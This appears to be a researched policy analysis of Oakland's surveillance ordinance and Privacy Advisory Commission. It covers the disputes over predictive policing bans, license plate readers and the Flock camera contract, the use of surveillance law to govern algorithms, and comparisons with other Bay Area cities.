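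Santa Cruz, one of PredPol's earliest customers, voted to ban predictive policing on June 23, 2020, and New Orleans followed in December, before Oakland did so in 2021. Several organizations have nevertheless called Oakland's 2021 bans the first in the country. The claim appears in CAIR-SFBA's *Civil Liberties Groups Celebrate Oakland City Council's Decision to Ban Predictive Policing*, a press release from the Bay Area office of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and local news outlets repeated it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers also calls Oakland the first, in a table that lists both earlier bans.

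Santa Cruz's ban is conditional. Under *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of its municipal code, the council can approve a predictive tool if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the tool protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. Oakland was not the first city to pass an unconditional ban either, because New Orleans had already prohibited predictive policing outright. EFF describes Oakland as the largest city to ban predictive policing, the first to include such a ban in a broader surveillance ordinance and, as far as EFF knew, the first to ban government use of voice recognition.

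### Can surveillance law govern algorithms?

A city can ban a technology it never wants, but most algorithmic systems need case-by-case decisions. Surveillance ordinances already provide a process for this, in which an agency describes the system, the public comments, and elected officials approve specific uses. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and compared it with efforts in five other cities. They concluded that these steps could help reveal whether an algorithmic system affects some groups more than others, although the laws' drafters did not have algorithms in mind.

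The same study found the main weakness of this approach. Seattle staff did not regard any of the surveillance technologies they reviewed as algorithmic, even though several used machine learning to recognize faces or read text from images. They focused on what data each product collected and how it affected privacy. Reviewers who do this can set good limits on storing and sharing data without asking how often the system makes mistakes or whose faces it misidentifies.

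In response, the researchers worked with civil rights groups to develop the toolkit described in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019). It contains a flowchart for recognizing algorithmic systems, a list of questions about how they might fail or discriminate, and an online demonstration of facial recognition. The team first planned it for government employees but switched to community advocates at its partners' request. Advocates can use the questions during public comment, but they still depend on an agency or vendor for the answers.

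Oakland's ordinance gives reviewers more information than a law focused only on data would, because impact reports must address bias and list any scores, logic or algorithm that a technology uses. The rules for annual reports are weaker because they require evidence that a tool is effective but do not specifically require an error rate.

The police laboratory used two programs, FaSTR and ArmedXpert, to process DNA profiles in 2025, according to its annual report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June. As evidence of effectiveness, the lab reported 414 completed requests and 239 database matches, although the categories of matches it listed add up to only 128. That section includes no error rates for the software.

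A dispute over Crime Tracer's replacement raised a similar issue in 2026. Police wanted to switch to a product from Peregrine Technologies under the existing use policy, a change commissioners had declined to endorse in April. They described the product as a records search platform and asked the council to approve, without competitive bidding, a three-year contract worth up to $1,024,000. In a comment on the City of Oakland's *Peregrine Technologies Contract* page, a member of the public argued that the product does much more. The commenter cited company materials describing software that combines dispatch, plate reader and body camera data, maps cell tower pings and supports gang intelligence work, and asked for a new impact report. If that description is right, the old policy would be poorly suited to the new product, even if the police already held all the data.

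### A test case: scoring benefits applications

Oakland's ordinance might cover a program that scores applications for public benefits using only information the city already has, because its definition of surveillance technology includes software that analyzes electronic information about individuals. Seattle's ordinance probably would not, because it excludes data that people knowingly and voluntarily provide. Oakland has already put a social services database, Apricot, through its review process. The Department of Violence Prevention uses Apricot to manage cases and grants, and it was on the commission's agenda in June 2026. But Oakland's ordinance also exempts city databases that contain no information from surveillance technology, so a department could argue that a benefits program falls outside it.

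Even if the review applied, it would catch some problems and miss others. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021) describes an example of each. Michigan used an algorithm that automatically denied food assistance to people with outstanding felony warrants. It improperly disqualified more than 19,000 residents without adequate notice or a chance to be heard. If the state had described that rule publicly before adopting it, someone might have asked about notice and appeals. Colorado's benefits system had more than 900 errors, which led to hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions. A public hearing on the system's purpose and data would probably not have uncovered the errors, because finding them would have required testing the software.

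Both were state systems, so a city ordinance could not have covered them. Bunnell proposes a different kind of body, an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission at the state or local level, with power to make rules, hear cases and enforce its decisions. The proposal responds partly to New York City's task force on automated decisions, which city officials led. Its members struggled to agree on what counted as an automated decision system and to get information from agencies, and the task force answered only one of the six questions the law had set.

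Oakland's commission is more independent than that task force, but it has none of the powers that Bunnell recommends. An agency with those powers would cost far more than a volunteer commission, and few cities have been willing to create even a volunteer commission. A 2019 bill in Washington State proposed something in between, requiring the state's chief privacy officer to approve a report on each new automated decision system before an agency could develop or buy it. Agencies would also have had to notify the people affected, explain decisions, allow appeals and make systems available for independent testing. These duties address the problems in Michigan and Colorado more directly than Oakland's impact report does.

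*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) found that municipalities generally lack mandatory registers of algorithms, standard impact assessments and dedicated ways to complain about automated decisions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities could do more by writing audit rights, documentation requirements and permitted uses into purchasing contracts. These terms could cover an algorithm used in a benefits program whether or not it counts as surveillance, but only if the city has staff who can carry out the audits.

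Recent local policies on AI rely mainly on guidance. Pflugerville, Texas, covered AI and surveillance tools in one law, but Berkeley, which has a surveillance ordinance, has addressed AI separately. *The Berkeley Rule* (City of Berkeley, 2026), a proposal to the council, encourages staff to consider ten principles, including transparency and civil liberties. In *Citywide Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Councilmember Shoshana O'Keefe asked for a separate policy on how city employees use AI tools.

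In 2024, Oakland set up a working group of staff from every department. The group has written interim security guidelines and an equity statement and run a trial of Microsoft Copilot, according to the city's *Request for Information (RFI) AI Use Case Pilots* (2026), which invites companies to propose further AI projects. A pilot that analyzed information about identifiable residents could still fall under the surveillance ordinance.

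## Whether advisory review restrains the police

Oakland's commission can only advise, so its influence on the police depends on what officers and the council do with the advice. A review may lead the police to disclose how they use a technology. It may also lead the council to change the terms of use, such as how long the police keep data, or to refuse the technology or end its use. Apart from the bans on facial recognition and predictive policing, Oakland has far more examples of disclosure and changed terms than of refusal. People who disagree about the commission often have different effects in mind.

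### Four views of the commission

In 2021, Tracy Rosenberg of the citizens' coalition Oakland Privacy told the local news site The Oaklandside that Oakland's model was far ahead of those in other places and had greatly reduced the effects of surveillance on residents. An early case supports her. Police had used cell site simulators to find suspects' phones since 2006, but they first explained this in public at the commission's second meeting, in 2016. The commission then drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. California had begun requiring warrants for this kind of tracking that January, so the public explanation and the yearly reports were probably the bigger change.

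The other case began in 2017, when Oakland police assisted a raid by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in West Oakland. The commission investigated and uncovered a little-known agreement with ICE, which the council later ended. This is the clearest example of the commission's work leading the city to stop a practice, although the city gave up a form of cooperation rather than a piece of equipment.

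Brian Hofer, then the commission's chair, told The Oaklandside that he did not think the model "can work at all without an inspector general." He thought volunteers should not handle raw police data, but needed full-time staff to inspect it and question departments for them. Oakland's Police Commission had that kind of help in 2021, but the privacy commission had no lawyer or inspector, and its only assigned employee, Joe DeVries, had other duties. Seattle's privacy program had a staff of 18, three of whom worked full time on the surveillance ordinance. Reem Suleiman, an Oakland commissioner, said members had no time to track down facts themselves, and asked what good the commission was if the police gave it incomplete information.

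Vincent Southerland, a law professor, examines surveillance ordinances from an abolitionist standpoint. Abolitionists want to end police surveillance, so they judge an ordinance by whether it leaves the police with fewer tools. By that measure, a hearing that ends in approval can do harm, because the police can then say that the public reviewed and accepted the technology. But the hearing can also give opponents the records and the occasion they need to organize against its use.

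Camera supporters point to a shortage of police. Oakland had 509 sworn officers in December 2025, while a study released by the council had recommended 877. *Surveillance, privacy concerns raised in debate over Flock cameras in Oakland* (Hassan, 2025) reports that Francisco Acosta, a local real estate agent, pointed out that police in many cities use cameras and asked why Oakland should be different. If the cameras do solve crimes, every month of review leaves some crimes unsolved, which harms the victims.

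### The fight over plate reader records

In 2019 Hofer asked the police for records on their license plate readers, 35 of which were then mounted on patrol cars. The department told him to file a public records request, even though he chaired a city commission. He filed one but never received all the records. That year, sheriff's deputies in neighboring Contra Costa County had held him and his brother at gunpoint after a license plate reader on a highway wrongly identified their rental car as stolen.

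A 2015 state law, SB 34, requires agencies with license plate readers to adopt a use policy and track who looks at the data. It also bars them from sharing the data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In February 2021 the commission recommended that the council suspend Oakland's plate readers for two years, because the police had not produced the annual audits or the records Hofer wanted. In May the council's Public Safety Committee instead told the police to give the commission the documents.

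The police returned in August with reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted that they had completed no audits for the three years before that. The records also showed that the department was keeping scans for two years, although its own policy set a limit of six months, and that the FBI had more access than the policy allowed. The commission failed to stop the use of license plate readers, but its recommendation led the police to release information that they had not provided during two years of requests.

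The effort wore the commissioners down. DeVries suggested that a few of them form a committee to work with the police, and nobody volunteered. Two asked Hofer privately whether they should resign in protest. DeVries blamed the problems on missteps and misunderstandings about what staff had to bring to the commission and when, not on deliberate obstruction by departments.

Hofer sued the city under the ordinance on September 2, 2021, on behalf of himself and Secure Justice, the nonprofit he runs. The city settled in 2024. According to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers*, Hofer says in a later petition that the city promised in the settlement to follow a revised police order on plate readers. The council approved a revised order on July 16, 2024, after the commission reviewed it, and police must now delete most scans after 30 days.

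Cutting the storage period for scans from two years to 30 days was probably the most important change to come out of the dispute. It took five years, and a lawsuit seems to have contributed at least as much as the commission's advice.

### The Flock vote

In July 2024 the police began using fixed cameras from Flock Safety. A year later they wanted to keep their 290 fixed cameras, add 40 that could pan, tilt and zoom, and connect privately owned security cameras to the same system. The two-year contract would cost up to $2,252,500, and the City of Oakland agenda item included a request for the council to waive competitive bidding.

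The commission voted 4–2 in October 2025 to recommend that the council reject the new use policy, according to *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly. That summer, the news site 404 Media had reported that police in other states were searching Flock data to support ICE investigations. Two commissioners then resigned, and one of them sued, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*. Hofer was still on the commission's roster in September but was off it by November 6.

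In the new suit, Hofer and Secure Justice alleged that Oakland had broken the 2024 settlement from the first day and had shared plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. They asked the court to stop the city from using plate readers at all. Their petition cites "millions of searches by external agencies," but the total is weak evidence by itself because dozens of California agencies had permission to search Oakland's data. The legal question is which searches were made for agencies that state law excludes.

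On November 17, the ACLU of Northern California's coalition letter *Shut Down Flock Safety's Mass Surveillance Network* (2025) asked the council to reject the policy and contract entirely. More than 100 people signed up to speak at the next day's Public Safety Committee meeting, most of them against the contract, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The committee split 2–2.

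The tie delayed the proposal by only four weeks. People expected an amended version to go back to the same committee, but the Rules and Legislation Committee sent the proposal straight to the full council, which approved it 7–1 on December 16, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Councilmember Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, voted yes. She and Charlene Wang had added further limits on sharing data outside California and a plan for five independent audits over the two years.

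These amendments address the commission's main concern, but also concerns raised by the coalition, in the lawsuit and by the scores of residents who spoke, so nobody can say how much the commission's vote contributed. The council did not treat a negative recommendation as a reason to refuse.

### From the annual report to the unsigned contract

The police reported in 2026 that Flock cameras had read license plates 638,747,333 times in Oakland in 2025, or about 1.75 million times a day, counting the same car each time it passed a camera. The department also revised its rules in April as part of a policy review. Two officials, including the city's chief privacy officer, must now approve any new data-sharing arrangement except in an emergency, and the police must audit searches by outside agencies every year. But the revision also loosened the rules by letting officers search the database over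 illegal dumping and share what they find with the public works department.

On June 4, 2026, the commission voted 5–0 to support both the annual report and the new rules. It had opposed a Flock policy eight months earlier, but that policy covered an expansion with private camera feeds, while the June vote concerned the existing plate readers. The commission's membership had also changed, with only three of the seven people on its September 2025 roster remaining. The June agenda in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission packet listed five names, which left no room for an absence. In March, members had been asked to approve minutes from as far back as May 2025.

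In the annual report, the police wrote that they were "not aware of any violations or potential violations" of the use policy. A month after endorsing the report, the commission heard about a serious problem. Draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) for September describe 374 searches of Oakland's data between October 2024 and November 2025 by the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among police agencies. Of these, 226 related to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a federal agency. The center had also let the Western States Information Network run searches through it.

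The police concluded that some of the searches broke SB 34. They cut off the center's access in November 2025 and later refused to restore it. In December, a police lieutenant assured the council that the contract had enough safeguards to keep federal and out-of-state agencies out of the data. The annual report, dated April 2026, lists the center among the agencies with access in 2024 but not in 2025, without explanation. Perhaps the department thought the question about violations covered only its own officers, but commissioners who read the report in June could not have learned from it that an outside agency had misused the system.

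This episode supports Hofer's argument about an inspector general. The police found the searches, judged them and ended the access on their own. The commission took up the matter in public eight months later and asked for more information in the next annual report. The episode also offers some support to the commission's defenders, because the police discovered the problem through an internal audit of searches, and they had done no audits for 2016 through 2018. San Francisco found almost 300 improper searches through the same two organizations, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026), published two weeks before the Oakland commission's meeting.

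In July the police asked a council committee to accept the annual reports and decide whether the city should keep using each technology. Most comments on the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* page opposed Flock, and several quoted the figure of 638 million plate reads, which the ordinance had required the police to publish.

By late August the city still had not signed the contract that the council approved in December. The Oakland Observer, a local newsletter, confirmed this with the police, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026). The existing cameras were still running, possibly under an agreement with the California Highway Patrol, but the 40 extra cameras and the private feeds were not yet in place. The newsletter's writer did not know why, but one theory was that the city was waiting for the outcome of pending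 litigation.

The delay matters for two of the four views. During the December debate, one supporter of Flock argued in a comment on a City of Oakland agenda page that residents did not need to trust the company, because the contract gave the city ownership of the data, audit rights and a way to end the agreement if anyone misused the data. Those protections depend on a signed contract, although the police order and state law apply without one. As for obstruction, the council approved the proposal about ten weeks after the commission's vote, but the contract then went unsigned for more than eight months, so advisory review was not the main cause of delay. If the litigation theory is right, though, the right to sue may have delayed the expansion longer than the commission could.

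### What the arrest figures can show

The police credit plate readers with 162 arrests in 2025, including 35 for robbery, 22 for carjacking and 19 for murder or manslaughter. The connection is clear in some cases, such as an armed robbery in which officers identified a suspect by tracing a car whose plates had been switched. But the department logged these outcomes itself, and the total does not show how many of the suspects officers would have caught without the readers.

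Some of the numbers are also unreliable. The annual report's text lists 174 recovered vehicles, but its table of offenses lists 25. The police separately report locating more than 140 cars linked to sideshows (illegal street gatherings for car stunts), which may explain most of the gap. The lieutenant who addressed the council in December 2025 claimed 98 arrests "since July 2024," but the annual report gives 98 as the total for July through December 2024 alone. The council was therefore voting on year-old figures that understated the department's case.

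The cameras read about 31 million plates a month in the second half of 2024 and 53 million a month in 2025, but arrests fell from about 16 a month to between 13 and 14. Staffing may be part of the reason. The system flagged roughly 650,000 stolen plates and stolen vehicles in 2025, but the police had turned off those notifications because they had too few officers to respond.

The lieutenant also told the council that the cameras deter crime, citing a large drop in homicides and carjackings. That is weak evidence, because crime can fall for many reasons. Flock and the police also chose camera locations using maps of where crime was already high, and where crime is unusually high, it often falls somewhat afterward whatever the police do. A better test would compare crime and the share of crimes solved in similar areas with and without cameras, before and after July 2024. It would also count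 misreads and mistaken stops. The annual report gives neither count, although police rules now require officers to check a plate by eye before they act on an alert.

### Bay Area cities that dropped Flock

Several nearby cities ended their Flock programs without a body like Oakland's. Mountain View police turned off all 30 of their cameras on February 2, 2026, after their own audit found that federal agencies could search the data despite Flock's assurances. The city council ended the contract later that month, according to Local News Matters' *Mountain View ends Flock Safety license plate reader contract* (2026). Santa Cruz dropped its Flock readers too. Santa Clara County, which has a surveillance ordinance but no commission, changed its surveillance policy, effectively barring the company, according to KQED's *Stanford Cuts Ties With Flock Safety, Shifts to New Surveillance Vendor*.

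In September 2026, as Albany's contract with Flock was about to end, the city rejected a replacement contract with Motorola for fewer cameras, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). In August, El Cerrito residents were still demanding that Flock take down its cameras after a removal deadline had passed, according to *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline* (Bailey, 2026).

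Other places kept the cameras or wavered. Richmond paused its system in December 2025 after learning that federal agencies could search its data, then voted 4–3 in March to turn it back on, according to 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site. By September its council was due to vote on a $12 million contract with another company. KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026) reported that Alameda County, which includes Oakland, extended its Flock contract on a 3–2 vote. San Francisco's mayor and other leading officials still supported the cameras in October.

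Some cities without a privacy commission have refused Flock, while Oakland did not refuse it despite having one. This comparison cannot show whether Oakland would have done more or less without its commission, because Oakland is larger than most of these cities and worry about crime and police staffing strongly influenced its debate. Refusing Flock also does not mean giving up plate readers. Stanford University, for example, replaced Flock with a Genetec system, and 48 Hills found that competing companies face the same problems with data sharing.

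Timing may help explain why Mountain View and Oakland reached different results. In both cities, police audits found that outsiders had unauthorized access. Mountain View's police announced the problem in a news release on January 30, and the council canceled the contract within a month. Oakland's police cut off the intelligence center's access in November 2025, but the commission did not receive a public report on it until July 2026, long after the council had voted.
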